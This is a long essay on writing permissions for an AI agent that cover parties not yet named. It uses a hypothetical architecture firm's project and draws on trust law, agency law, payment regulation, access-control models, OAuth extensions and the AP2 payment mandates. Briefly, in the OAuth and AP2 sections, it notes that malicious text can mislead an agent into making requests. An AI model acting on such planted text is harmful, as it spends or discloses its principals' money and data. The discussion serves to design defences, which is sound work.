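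To save effort, the regulation also lets a payer approve a batch of payments together, with the code tied to the total and the specified payees. Article 16 lets banks skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to 30 euros, even to a payee the customer has never paid before. The bank must apply it again once such payments exceed 100 euros in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses. For small sums, the regulation therefore caps the loss instead of requiring a check on the payee.

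The details may change. In November 2025 the Council of the EU and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of the directive behind these rules. Developers are also designing payment mandates that limit how much agents can pay and to whom.

If the Harbour firm's bank has the supplier on a trusted list, the entry refers to the old account. Paying the new owner's account requires a new entry, which the director would have to authenticate. Once the director has confirmed the account, the agent can resume ordering board and paper without asking.

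### Acts that a broad grant leaves out

Agency law has a further safeguard, which concerns the kind of act more than the party. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, such as buying supplies from a company the agent owns. To obtain this consent, the agent must act in good faith, disclose the material facts and deal fairly. Under section 8.06(1)(b), the consent must also concern either a specific act or transaction, or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship.

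Under section 8.06, an art collector can therefore agree in advance that her buyer may also bid for other collectors, even if she doesn't know their names, because she can foresee the conflict and decide whether the buyer's services are worth it. But she can't give valid consent to whatever the buyer may do in his own interest, because she can't judge what she would be giving up.

The company that makes a program has interests in this sense, though the program itself does not. Suppose the maker of the Harbour agent also owned the summarising service and earned a fee for each upload. A permission to "use whatever tools you need" would be a poor basis for sending the minutes there. The director should know about the fee and agree to that type of arrangement first.

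Statutes on powers of attorney use a similar technique. A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another to act for them, sometimes for years and after the principal can no longer supervise. Section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law that many US states have adopted, lists acts that the agent may perform only if the document expressly grants the power. These acts include making gifts, changing who will receive property when the principal dies, and delegating the authority to someone else. A general grant of authority to do everything the principal could do does not cover them.

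The principal has to consider each of these powers separately, since silence counts as a refusal, but she doesn't have to list who may receive gifts. If she grants a general power to make gifts, the agent may choose the recipients, and the Act by default caps the amount each one may receive at a limit in federal tax law. An AI agent's permission could likewise require an express grant for three powers: disclosing files outside the firm, accepting contract terms and passing access to another agent. A broad phrase such as "manage the project" should not confer any of them. An express grant is not enough by itself, however, because "may disclose files outside the firm" would still cover disclosure to the client's lawyer.

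### Four factors that recur

These rules require someone to look at the grounds for each person, know who each company is, approve each payee once, or specify the type of act. They seldom require the grantor to name every party in advance. Four factors explain much of the variation among the rules.

The most important consideration is whether anyone can undo the act. Officers who seize an object during a search can return it, but they cannot undo the intrusion. A payment may be hard to recover, and a gift usually is. Such acts need a decision beforehand, because a later complaint cannot prevent the loss.

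A second factor is harm to people who have not consented. The director may risk the firm's money and margins, but has no right to risk exposing what the client's staff said in confidence. This is why probable cause to search Greg did not extend to Ybarra, and why a controller stays responsible under either form of authorisation. Contracts and legal duties that protect the affected people can make a general permission acceptable, as they do for sub-processors.

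How easily the parties can be identified affects the form of the permission. A company can easily supply its name, address and contact person, so the EDPB has good reason to ask for them even when the risk is low. In *Chatrie*, the police wanted the warrant because they did not know whom to look for. When a grantor can't identify the parties in advance, the permission has to describe them, and somebody should check whether the reason for the permission applies to each person who fits the description.

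The remaining factor is the burden of asking, including the delay and the attention it takes. This matters most for frequent, minor acts. Lawmakers have reduced this burden without giving up control, for instance through lists of trusted payees and notices of changes.

No statute combines the factors into a formula. A reasonable starting point is to require individual authorisation when an act is hard to undo and could seriously harm the grantor or someone who hasn't agreed to it. A general permission with notice is enough when the new party is identifiable, other safeguards limit the harm, and the grantor has time to object. An open permission, with no notice for each new party, suits acts that would do little damage whoever the other party is.

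### Sorting the Harbour acts

The director could use these categories to rewrite the permissions of March.

| Act | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send the cost estimate to the client's lawyer | Individual authorisation | Nobody can recall the file, and it could damage the firm's position in the negotiation |
| Pay the supplier's new bank account | Individual authorisation, once for the account | The account may be fraudulent, and the director can confirm it in one call |
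| Upload minutes to a service that has no contract with the firm | Individual authorisation | The minutes affect the client's staff, and the firm must check the service and agree terms |
| Send floor plans to a freelancer the project lead has hired | General permission with notice | She is identifiable, needs the plans and has signed an agreement |
| Upload minutes to a new sub-processor of a service already under contract | General permission with notice | The contract limits what the newcomer may do, and the firm can object before the change |
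| Buy up to 30 euros of supplies from an unfamiliar shop, within the monthly limit | Open permission | The possible loss is small |
| Send the firm's published brochure to anyone who asks | Open permission | The information is already public |

The same newcomer can fall into more than one category, depending on the act. The lawyer, for example, can receive the brochure without anyone's approval.

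Notifying the director need not delay the contractor's work. The agent can send the notice when the project lead signs the contractor's agreement, a few days before the contractor starts. If the director objects, the agent withholds the plans until the director and the project lead have settled the matter. Notice sent after the contractor has the plans would be of little use, since the director could no longer prevent the disclosure.

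The proposed rule for small purchases is looser than the firm's current practice of buying from one shop. It is acceptable only because a monthly limit applies alongside the 30-euro limit. Without a limit on the total, an agent could spend a lot through small orders, which is why Article 16 limits the number of consecutive payments as well as the size of each.

### Is individual authorisation too costly?

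People who want agents to work independently can object that individual authorisation defeats the purpose of a standing permission. If the Harbour agent met forty new parties a month and the director spent three minutes on each, the reviews would take two hours a month, and the delays might cost the firm more than the director's time. A processor with 2,000 customers who each insisted on specific authorisation would need 2,000 written approvals before it could replace one sub-processor, and a single refusal could force it to keep the old one running. Once a grantor starts approving requests without reading them, individual authorisation provides a record of consent but little protection.

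This is a good argument against asking about everything, but a weaker one against asking only about acts that are hard to undo and affect other people, because there are usually fewer of them. If thirty-five of the agent's forty new parties were small shops or people who wanted the brochure, the director would have five decisions to make, which would take about fifteen minutes. One decision can also cover many later acts, as when a payer adds a trusted beneficiary.

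The officers in *Chatrie* could have grouped their questions in the same way. They applied for the warrant 25 days after the robbery, and the first step produced only 19 users. They could have returned to the magistrate once, with reasons for choosing each of the nine, so that someone independent could review the choice. US law already allows a search without a warrant when urgent circumstances make it reasonable.

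Effort and expense can also be safeguards. In *Chatrie* the Court recalled that, before the digital age, police rarely followed a suspect for long because it was difficult and expensive. Location databases removed much of that effort. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. These figures show how quickly officials can come to rely on an easy way of reaching people they have not identified, though not how many of the warrants were justified. An agent similarly makes it easy to send a file to one more recipient. The grantor saves time if the agent doesn't ask first, but the people described in the file bear much of the risk.

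## Describing permitted parties who cannot yet be named

When the director wrote the permission in March, nobody had hired the lighting designer yet, so the permission could cover her only by description. Any such description gives somebody the power to let newcomers in. That may be the director, but it may also be the project lead, a clerk who edits staff records, or another company.

### Five ways to write "who"

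The simplest way to describe permitted parties is to list their names. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines two alternatives. Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, and people get the permissions of the role they hold. Attribute-based access control bases permissions on recorded facts about the person, the file, the action and the surroundings. Relationship-based access control, which *Overlaying Governance* builds on, uses links, such as a person's membership of a group that owns a folder. The last method starts with a wide group and excludes some of its members.

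| Form | Harbour wording | Who can let a newcomer in | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of names | "These six employees" | Whoever may edit the list | The agent refuses new colleagues and keeps serving people who have left |
| Role or class | "The project team" | Whoever appoints people to the team | The firm may never have settled who counts as a member |
| Attributes | "Anyone assigned to Harbour who has signed a confidentiality agreement" | Whoever edits the records | An edit made for some other purpose changes who has access |
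| Relationship | "Anyone who reports to the project lead, directly or through others" | Anyone who can add a link to the chain | Long chains reach people the director has never heard of |
| Everyone except | "Anyone but our competitors" | Nobody needs to, because newcomers start inside | A competitor founded next month is not on the list of exclusions |

*Overlaying Governance* reduces such rules to a test of whether the requester belongs to a set. For a file *o* and a kind of access *r*, the policy defines a set Users(*o*, *r*), and the system allows a request from *u* exactly when *u* ∈ Users(*o*, *r*). A role becomes a group, many attribute rules become conditions on a link, and an exclusion removes one set from another. The choice of form therefore affects who can later change the set more than it affects what a grantor can express.

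### Any given person is or is not in the class

English courts have long dealt with gifts to people the giver could not name. In a discretionary trust, trustees hold property for a described class of people and choose who within it receives something. In 1941 Bertram Baden set up a fund for the staff of Matthew Hall & Co. Ltd. The trustees could make grants to employees, former employees, and the relatives and dependants of either. Baden died in 1960, and his executors claimed the money for his estate, arguing that the description was too uncertain. The dispute reached the House of Lords in *McPhail v Doulton, sub nom Re Baden's Deed Trusts (No 1)* (1970).

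Under a 1955 precedent, the trust was valid only if somebody could draw up a complete list of its beneficiaries, and no one could realistically list the relatives of everyone who had ever worked at the company. Lord Wilberforce, for the majority, discarded that rule for reasons reprinted in a blog post, *Extracts from the speeches of Lord Hodson (dissenting) and Lord Wilberforce* (2009). He said a sensible trustee would not want a list, because it "would tell him little that he needs to know", and would instead survey the field by category and then consider individuals. He held that a trust is valid if one can say with certainty that "any given individual is or is not a member of the class".

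Lord Hodson objected that a court must be able to take over a trust that its trustees neglect, and that it cannot do so without knowing who the beneficiaries are. He accepted the looser "is or is not" test for a mere power, which its holder may use but need not. An agent's permission is much closer to a power than to a trust. The Harbour agent may share files with the team but has no duty to give every member a copy, so it never needs to know who all the members are. Using the "is or is not" test here is therefore compatible with Lord Hodson's dissent.

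Before granting anything, a director can apply the test by asking colleagues whether the wording covers a few imaginary people: a freelancer, an intern, the client's manager who attends the weekly meeting. If their answers differ, the wording should be revised. Wilde (2020), in *Can arbiters resolve conceptual uncertainty regarding trust beneficiaries?*, explains that "my employees" passes the test and "my deserving employees" does not, because nobody can say what "deserving" means. In *Public Trustee v Butler* (2012), the court rejected "deserving relatives" even though "relatives" alone was clear enough. A permission for "trusted consultants" has the same defect. However, the courts require only practical certainty, and will settle some borderline cases if the description is basically clear.

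Lord Wilberforce also mentioned classes that are clearly defined but "hopelessly wide", such as, possibly, "all the residents of Greater London". A later English court refused to uphold a trust with about two and a half million potential beneficiaries, calling it unworkable. Trustees cannot sensibly survey so many people. An agent can check one party at a time, so the grantor loses a useful warning that the class is too wide. If the grantor lets the agent share files with "anyone with a client email address", the agent will treat everyone in that class as permitted, even if there is little reason to share files with most of them.

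### Vague words and missing proof

The Lords sent the Baden case back to the Chancery Division to decide whether the trust passed the new test. It reached the Court of Appeal in 1972 as *Re Baden's Deed Trusts (No 2)*, and the judges upheld the trust. They distinguished conceptual uncertainty, where the words describing the class have no clear meaning, from evidential uncertainty, where the words are clear but the proof is missing. In Wilde's example, "relatives of employees" is a clear idea, but a fire could destroy the records that show who the employees were.

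The three judges disagreed about how much proof a valid trust needs. On Wilde's reading, Lord Justice Stamp appeared to require enough evidence to identify every potential beneficiary. Lord Justice Megaw required such evidence only for a substantial number, and accepted that the status of many others might remain unproven. Lord Justice Sachs required no minimum, and treated anyone not proven to be in the class as outside it.

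Sachs's rule is to refuse by default, a principle that computer security developed independently. Megaw allowed for three answers (in, out and not proven), but an agent about to send a file can only send it or hold it back. If the agent treats "not proven" as "out", it always has a definite action to take, and the newcomer has to prove that she belongs. This usually makes sense because she is likely to have the proof. The lighting designer, for example, can produce her signed agreement in a minute. The rule is harsher on people who belong but whose paperwork is held by someone on holiday.

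It also solves only half of the problem with "the project team". If a newcomer lacks proof, the agent can tell them which document would supply it. But if the wording is too vague to settle whether a freelance designer belongs to the team, no document will help, because the director still has to decide. The agent can safely refuse the designer the plans, but the same doubt will arise with the next freelancer unless the director writes the answer into the permission.

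The distinction between doubts about meaning and doubts about fact is less clear in practice. Lord Denning called the distinction "most unfortunate" in *Re Tuck's Settlement Trusts*. Suppose the designer's engagement ended on Friday and she is still answering the lead's questions on Monday. One could call this a doubt about what "member" means or about whether the lead has extended her contract, and the director's answer would settle both.

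An agent need not stop work while it is unclear exactly who belongs to a class. Wilde describes a more generous rule for separate gifts such as "£1,000 to each of my friends", under which anyone who is a friend "on any reasonable test" gets the money and doubtful claimants do not. The six employees belong to the project team on any reasonable test, so the agent can keep serving them. Lindsay McKay, an academic critic of the rule, argued that most claimants would be borderline cases, where trustees are likely to err and people lack the confidence to challenge them. That criticism applies to agents too, since a freelancer on a short contract may not want to dispute a decision made by her client's software.

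Courts are stricter about words that take a gift away. A condition such as "unless he marries outside the Jewish faith" must be fully certain, or it is void and the gift survives. An agent's permission should not follow this rule, because doubt about whether a furniture maker is a competitor would then void the exclusion in "anyone but our competitors" and leave "anyone". The agent should treat doubtful cases as excluded. It is safer still to attach the exclusion to a limited group, as in "employees, except those working on the rival bid", so that only employees can receive the files if the exclusion fails.

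### Naming someone to decide

Pointing to a record can make vague words definite. Wilde imagines an eccentric who leaves money to "my friends" and keeps an Official List of Friends on his living room wall. A court could accept the list as proof of whom he meant, even though nobody knows what he meant by friendship. Similarly, the director could define "the project team" as the members of a group called "Harbour" in the firm's staff directory. That would settle who is on the team, but the director would then have to consider who can edit the group.

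Another way to deal with an unclear description is to appoint someone to decide who fits it. The settlement in *Re Tuck* let a Chief Rabbi decide whether somebody was of "Jewish blood and faith". Lord Denning would have let such decisions stand unless the decision-maker misbehaved or reached a wholly unreasonable result. Other English decisions conflict with his view, but Wilde notes that the three leading ones all concerned trustees who would have been ruling on the limits of their own trust. He thinks the person making the gift should be free to appoint anyone. Since the courts may not agree, he advises drafters to define a narrow class and give the trustees a power to add people individually.

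The Harbour version would be "the six employees named below and anyone the project lead adds by name". This makes clear who is permitted and who can add others. Letting the agent add people would be unwise, because a newcomer would then only need to persuade the agent that she belongs.

### Whoever controls the record controls the permission

In *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2014), written for the US standards institute NIST, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues describe how a rule based on attributes, such as job and department, can cover people its author does not know. In their example, nurse practitioners in a hospital's cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. When the hospital hires another nurse practitioner, the personnel office records her job and department, and she can open the records without anybody changing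 the rule. If she moves to another department, updating her department in the personnel record ends her access. Hu and colleagues count this ability to accommodate the "external (unanticipated) user" among the main benefits of the method.

The drawback is that the personnel office now decides who sees the heart patients' records. Anyone who can enter "Cardiology" in the right field can give access to them, including a clerk who doesn't know that the rule exists. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a large organisation needs machinery for managing attributes, but they don't cover it in detail, and they assume that each user already has a trustworthy identity. Checking a claimed attribute is a separate task, and even an accurate record can admit somebody the grantor would have refused, if the person who made the entry had a different purpose in mind.

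A group's owner can let other organisations control part of its membership. SPKI/SDSI, a digital certificate scheme from the 1990s, supports this through a naming system designed by Ronald Rivest and Butler Lampson. Every participant has a cryptographic key and defines their own names, so the director's "project team" and the client's "project team" are different names. A name with several members works as a group. To add a member, the name's owner signs a certificate. The new member can be a key, which stands for one person or machine, or another name, including one that somebody else owns.

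Suppose the director adds the lead's "crew" to the project team, and the lead adds an engineering consultancy's "Harbour engineers" group to the crew. The consultancy can now put people on the director's team by signing a certificate. The director's certificate does not change, and someone reading it would learn nothing about the engineers.

### Who could ever get in

Following the links shows who belongs to the team today. A grantor should also ask who could belong to it later, through changes that other people are free to make. *Beyond Proof-of-Compliance* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2005) calls such questions security analysis and studies policy languages in which groups can include other groups, much as in SPKI/SDSI.

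Their analysis starts from a policy *P* and a set of restrictions *R*, which lists the groups that untrusted parties cannot enlarge and those they cannot shrink. It determines whether others can change *P*, while respecting *R*, into a policy *P′* that makes a party *u* a member of the class. There are infinitely many possible changes, so a program cannot try them all.

In these policy languages, adding a statement never removes a member from a group. Li and colleagues could therefore examine only one worst case, in which every group that untrusted parties may enlarge already contains everybody. A party who is still outside the permitted class in that case can never enter it. The calculation takes polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the policy. For an older, more general model of access rights, no program can always give the answer.

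Comparing two changing groups is harder. For example, the director might ask whether everyone who could ever receive the cost estimate will always be an employee. Li and colleagues showed that a program can answer this kind of question quickly for policies written in the simplest of their languages. Once a policy can require membership of two groups at once, or can refer to groups through the members of other groups, the problem becomes computationally hard, though a program can still solve it in principle.

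The director can do the easier analysis for Harbour on paper. The consultancy may put anyone in its group, so the director should assume that the group, and therefore the project team, contains everybody, including the client's lawyer. If the permission also requires each member to appear in the firm's own register of signed confidentiality agreements, the team can include only people in that register. If others can edit a list of exclusions, the director should assume it is empty, because deleting a name from it lets somebody in.

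### The Harbour permission written three ways

The director can write the March permissions as a list, a class or an attribute rule. In the class version, "the project team" means the Harbour group in the staff directory, which the project lead maintains. The attribute rule uses staff records that include freelancers.

| | Name list | Class | Attribute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive files | The six named employees | The project team | Drawings: anyone with a current Harbour assignment in the staff records and a duty of confidentiality. Other files: employees who meet the same conditions |
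| Which services may process files | Services the director has named | The tools the team uses | Services with a current data-processing contract in the firm's register |
| Whom the agent pays for regular orders | The shop, by name | The firm's regular suppliers | A seller whose company number, owner and bank account match the entry the director approved |

The four newcomers get different results.

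| Newcomer | Name list | Class | Attribute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor, who wants the floor plans | Refused | Allowed once the lead adds her, and the cost estimate too | Allowed until her three weeks end, but not the cost estimate |
| Client's lawyer, to whom a designer wants to send the cost estimate | Refused | Refused unless somebody adds him to the group | Refused, because he has no staff record |
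| Hosted summarising service | Refused | Allowed as soon as the team uses it | Refused until the firm signs a contract |
| Supplier under its new owner | Paid, because the name is the same | Paid, because it is still a regular supplier | Payment held, because the owner and account have changed |

The name list correctly withholds files from the lawyer and the service, but it also stops the contractor from working and fails to catch the one newcomer who arrives under a name already on the list. Permitting a class lets the contractor work but gives her far more access than she needs. The phrase "the tools the team uses" is also nearly circular, because using a tool is enough to permit it.

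Only the attribute rule gives the right answer in all four cases, but this is weak evidence in its favour because whoever wrote it knew about the four newcomers, and a director writing in March would not. If a fifth newcomer, a structural engineer hired by the client, urgently needed a floor plan, the agent would refuse him under the same rule because he had no staff record, although the director would probably be glad to help.

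### From 6 members to 19

Suppose the Harbour group in the directory grows from 6 members to 19 over the next year. The project lead adds three new employees and the lighting designer individually. He also wants everyone involved to see the project calendar, so he adds the firm's model workshop and the consultancy as groups. The workshop has three employees at the time and later hires two more. The consultancy puts four engineers in its group.

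That makes 13 newcomers. The lead considered four of them as members of the project team. The other nine gained access to the Harbour files, including the cost estimate, although nobody had decided they should. The lead had never seen the names of six of the nine: the two later workshop hires and the four engineers. The lighting designer finished her work in June but still has access because nobody removed her from the group.

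| Version of the permission | People who can receive the cost estimate after a year |
|---|---|
| Name list | 6 |
| Attribute rule | 9 |
| Attribute rule, after the bookkeeper's edit | 14 |
| Class | 19 |

Under the attribute rule, the three new employees join the original six. The rule excludes the consultancy's engineers, who have no staff records, and the workshop's employees, who have no Harbour assignment. The bookkeeper then needs to bill the workshop's hours to the client, which the software allows only if each employee's record shows the project. She adds it to five records, which is correct for billing but also lets those five people ask the agent for the firm's margins.

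The director could avoid this by basing the rule on a field that is used only for file access and that only the project lead can change. Requiring notice would also help, as the GDPR does under a general authorisation. If the agent had to tell the director about each newcomer before first sending them a file, the class version would have produced at most 13 messages in a year. The first message about an engineer from the consultancy would probably have prompted the director to look at how the group was growing.

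## Writing the limits into the agent's credentials

When the agent requests a floor plan from the firm's file server, the server receives the request and an access token. It grants or denies access based on these and any records it can look up. It can't apply the director's attribute rule unless somebody has built that rule into the token or the lookup. A scoped token is a digital credential that limits what its holder may do, where and for how long.

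### How OAuth issues a token

OAuth 2.0 lets a program use part of someone's account without their password. In the Harbour case, it involves the director (the "resource owner" in OAuth's terms), the agent (the "client"), the firm's login service (the "authorisation server") and the file server (the "resource server").

1. The agent's software sends the director's browser to the login service with a request for certain access.
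2. The login service confirms that it is dealing with the director, displays the request and asks for consent.
3. If the director agrees, the login service returns a short-lived code, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token.
4. The agent keeps the token and attaches it to each request it sends to the file server.
5. The file server checks that the login service issued the token, that it hasn't expired and that it covers the request. To do this, it either verifies the login service's digital signature or asks the login service about the token.

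The director takes part only in the second step. The agent can repeat the last two steps for as long as it has a valid token, so one click can create a standing permission.

The usual way to ask for access in the first step is to name a scope, a short label such as `files.read` whose meaning the file server's designers have fixed. The label specifies a kind of operation but not which documents it applies to, so the agent could open the cost estimate or another client's folder as easily as a floor plan. It also doesn't limit why the agent may read a file, who may receive the contents, or how many times the agent may read it.

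Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell write in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that scopes are good enough for simple, unchanging requests, but not for a request to transfer 45 euros to one particular merchant. Designers could invent narrower scopes, such as `harbour.drawings.read`. That works well for a handful of folders but not for payments, because each new amount or recipient would need a new scope.

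### Three additions to OAuth

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, publishes its standards as numbered documents called RFCs. Three of these RFCs add limits that an OAuth scope lacks.

RFC 8707 describes a way to restrict where a token works. The agent's software names the server it intends to use, and the login service records that server as the token's audience. Other servers should then reject the token. Without this restriction, a token with the scope `read` might work at both a mail service and a file store, a risk that Lodderstedt and colleagues also mention.

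RFC 9449 limits who can use an agent's access token. An ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy. Under RFC 9449, the agent's software creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps one secret, and the login service puts a fingerprint of the other in the token. The agent signs a short proof with its secret key for every request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The standard doesn't protect against an outsider who persuades the agent to make a request, because the agent will sign that request too.

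RFC 9396, by Lodderstedt and colleagues, replaces the label with a list of structured records, called `authorization_details`, that describe what the token is for. Each record must have a type and can include five common fields: the server's location, the actions, the kinds of data, a specific resource and the level of privilege. Designers can also add their own fields. One example authorises a payment of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A" and includes the merchant's bank account number.

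If an agent doesn't know in advance which documents it needs, RFC 9396 allows it to leave that part of the request open. The user can then choose the documents on the consent screen, and the login service can add the choice to the token. In one example, a program asks to read a medical record without knowing its number, and the user selects the record. This method doesn't work for the lighting designer, because there was nobody to select in March.

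None of the five common fields specifies a recipient or a purpose. A designer can add a recipient field, and the server can enforce it. A purpose field is less useful because the server can record the agent's stated reason, such as "lighting design", but usually can't verify it.

### A token for the Harbour agent

The following token expresses the director's attribute rule for files as fields that the file server could check. The field `recipient_rule` is invented, but RFC 9396 allows additions of this kind.

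```json
{
  "iss": "firm-login",
  "sub": "director",
  "client_id": "harbour-agent",
  "aud": "file-server",
  "exp": 1777888800,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-agent-key" },
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "project-files", "identifier": "harbour",
      "actions": ["read"],
      "datatypes": ["drawings", "minutes", "estimates"] },
    { "type": "project-files", "identifier": "harbour",
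      "actions": ["share"],
      "datatypes": ["drawings"],
      "recipient_rule": "assigned-and-confidential" },
    { "type": "project-files", "identifier": "harbour",
      "actions": ["share"],
      "datatypes": ["minutes", "estimates"],
      "recipient_rule": "assigned-employees" }
  ]
}
```

There are three records because each action listed in a record applies to every kind of file listed there. If a single record listed "read" and "share" beside all three kinds of file, the agent could share the cost estimate under the looser rule for drawings.

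| Field | What it means | Newcomers it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss`, `sub`, `client_id` | The login service issued the token to the Harbour agent on the director's authority | None, though the fields help a later investigation | Any of the four |
| `aud` | Only the file server should accept the token | The supplier, in the sense that the agent can't pay anyone with this token | A payment made with a different credential |
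| `exp` | The token expires at 10:00 UTC on 4 May 2026 | None in particular | Anything the agent does before then |
| `cnf` | Whoever uses the token must prove possession of the agent's key | The summarising service, if the agent gives it the token to fetch the minutes | The same service, if the agent reads the minutes and uploads the text |
| `identifier`, `datatypes` | The token covers three kinds of Harbour file | The contractor, if she asks for another project's files | Disclosure of the files it does cover |
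| `actions`, `recipient_rule` | The agent may read all three kinds, but may share them only with people who satisfy the rule | The lawyer, and the contractor if she asks for the cost estimate | An email to the lawyer with the estimate attached |

The contractor gets the floor plans, as the director would want. Because the login service put a rule in the token, the file server looks her up in the staff records when the agent makes the request. A list of permitted recipients would let the server decide without consulting anything else, but a contractor hired after the token was issued would have to wait for the next one. The rule's drawback is that the server depends on the staff records, including any edits the bookkeeper has made for billing.

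This token can't stop information from the minutes reaching the summarising service or the lawyer, because the file server controls only the requests sent to it. Once the agent has read the minutes, it can upload the text or paste it into an email without contacting the file server again. The director could remove the agent's right to read the minutes, but then it couldn't write the digest either. The firm therefore also needs to limit the agent's outgoing mail and web connections.

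A broad scope left over from an earlier setup can also undo the limits set in the detailed records. RFC 9396 lets a request contain both scopes and detailed records, each with its own requirements, but recommends that a service use only one of the two. If the firm's software still requests `files.read`, the new token could include the old right to read everything.

The token doesn't limit the number of uses, and adding a limit to it would not be enough. A signed token is identical on its first use and its hundredth, so something outside the token has to count the uses. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both obey their limits, but the user receives two items. Zhou and Zhang propose checking and reserving the remaining quantity in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both claim the last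 item.

Retries cause a similar problem. If the shop's reply to an order never arrives, the agent may retry an order that has already gone through. The shop can recognise the repeat if both attempts have the same identifier, but the identifier may not match if the agent rewords the order or switches tools. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on combined actions one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

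### Limits lost in translation

A server can check a token correctly and still allow something the user never approved. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system accurately records the content and the recipient, but the credential it issues grants a general right to send mail. The mail service confirms that the credential is genuine and delivers whatever the agent sends, including a copy to Bob. Further checks on the credential would not help, because it no longer limits the content or the recipient.

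Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition:

α(E(M(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

Here *P* is the policy the user approved, and M(*P*) is the set of controls, meaning credentials and checks, built to carry it out. E(M(*P*)) is the set of effects those controls allow. The function α redescribes those effects in the policy's own terms, such as "sent the summary to Alice". ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The condition is that the policy permits every effect the controls allow. In the mail example, ⟦*P*⟧ contains one effect, the summary going to Alice. The general right to send mail also allows the summary to go to Bob, which is outside that set.

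Controls that block something the policy permits still satisfy the condition, though they prevent some useful work. The condition also doesn't test whether the policy captures what the user wanted. If the director had mistakenly approved the lawyer as a recipient, controls that matched the policy perfectly would let the agent send him the cost estimate.

A program can sometimes check the condition automatically, but only if the policy and tool descriptions are in a sufficiently simple formal language, α does not overlook any effect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. The second requirement is harder to meet than it looks. For example, an address at the firm's domain, such as `harbour@`, may be a mailing list that includes the client's lawyer, whom somebody added for a meeting invitation. If α treats the address as one recipient, it will miss the lawyer.

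RFC 9396 requires the login service to reject any request containing a type or field it doesn't recognise, so it can't drop `recipient_rule` and grant the rest. The login service must also make the approved details available to the file server. But whoever builds the file server decides how it interprets them, and a server that read `actions` but ignored `recipient_rule` would repeat the problem in the mail example.

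Where a service can't check recipients, Zhou and Zhang recommend enforcing the limit before the request reaches the service. Two systems in their survey do this. In MiniScope, an intermediary forwards the agent's requests and never gives the agent a reusable credential. In SUDP, a custodian holds the credentials and performs only the operation the user approved. An intermediary would suit the Harbour firm's mail because it could check each attachment and address against the director's rule, even if the mail provider offered only a general permission to send.

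### Payment mandates and unknown merchants

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google Cloud announced in September 2025, is meant to preserve a user's limits through to payment. It uses signed digital records called mandates, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods. The company that supplies the payment credential and any card network involved check the Payment Mandate, which covers the money.

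If the user is present, they approve a closed mandate for one finalized purchase. If not, they sign an open mandate beforehand, containing constraints and the agent's public key. The agent later finds a purchase, completes a closed mandate and signs it with its own key. Whoever checks the mandates must use deterministic code, not a language model, to confirm that the purchase meets every constraint.

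A user can limit an agent to certain merchants by listing them in advance. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines a constraint for allowed merchants, and its *Payment Mandate* defines one for allowed payees. Each entry has an identifier, a name and, optionally, a website. Neither document defines a constraint for a class of merchants, such as "any shop that sells model board". Developers can add constraints by specifying a type, a data format and an evaluation method, but the companies that check mandates would have to support them.

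If the user doesn't mention merchants, the agent can choose any merchant that meets the remaining constraints, because the specification doesn't mark either list as compulsory. But an empty list of allowed merchants rules out every merchant, since the merchant must appear among the entries the agent reveals, and there are none. Unlike the specification, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act treats silence about gifts as a refusal.

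Leaving the merchant open makes sense for some purchases. Someone who wants a particular pair of shoes for under 100 dollars may not care who sells them, and the constraints on the item and price limit the possible loss. Leaving the merchant open is riskier when the goods are loosely described. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop malicious text from misleading an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the constraints to limit the damage. Without a list of merchants or items, a misled agent could spend the whole budget at a fraudulent shop.

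The two lists also offer different protection. The merchant checks the list of allowed merchants, so a dishonest merchant would be deciding whether its own sale was allowed. A different company checks the list of allowed payees, so a user worried about fraud should set that list even if the merchant list looks sufficient.

The Harbour director could use two open Payment Mandates, one for the regular shop and one for orders of up to 30 euros from anybody. AP2 counts spending separately for each mandate, so a budget of 500 euros in each would allow 1,000 in total. To keep the total at 500, the director would have to divide the money, perhaps 400 euros for the regular shop and 100 for the rest. Each budget covers the whole life of its mandate, so the director would need to sign new mandates every month to renew it.

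The specification is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its short examples gives the maximum as 100.50. A company that followed the definition would read 3000 as 30 euros, while one that followed the example might read it as 3,000 euros.

The list of payees would probably not detect the supplier's change of owner in September. The shop keeps its name and website, so its entry still matches unless its identifier also changes. The payment example in RFC 9396 would detect the change because it includes the payee's bank account number, which is different under the new owner. AP2's first version, however, is designed for methods such as credit and debit cards, where the buyer doesn't enter the seller's account number.

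### What is standard, drafted and in use

The IETF has published all three additions to OAuth as standards, the latest two in 2023. One of these, RFC 9396 by Lodderstedt and colleagues, standardises a common format for carrying authorisation details, but each service defines its own record types, and there is no general method for determining whether one set of details is narrower than another. A firm that rents its file storage can't add a field such as `recipient_rule` unless the provider supports it.

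Work on describing a credential's contents is still at the draft stage. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for programs to discover which details a service expects, and a standard error for requests that supply too few. AP2 is at version 0.2, and its developers have handed further standardisation to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, already has authorisation rules based on OAuth, but Zhou and Zhang describe its scopes as coarse.

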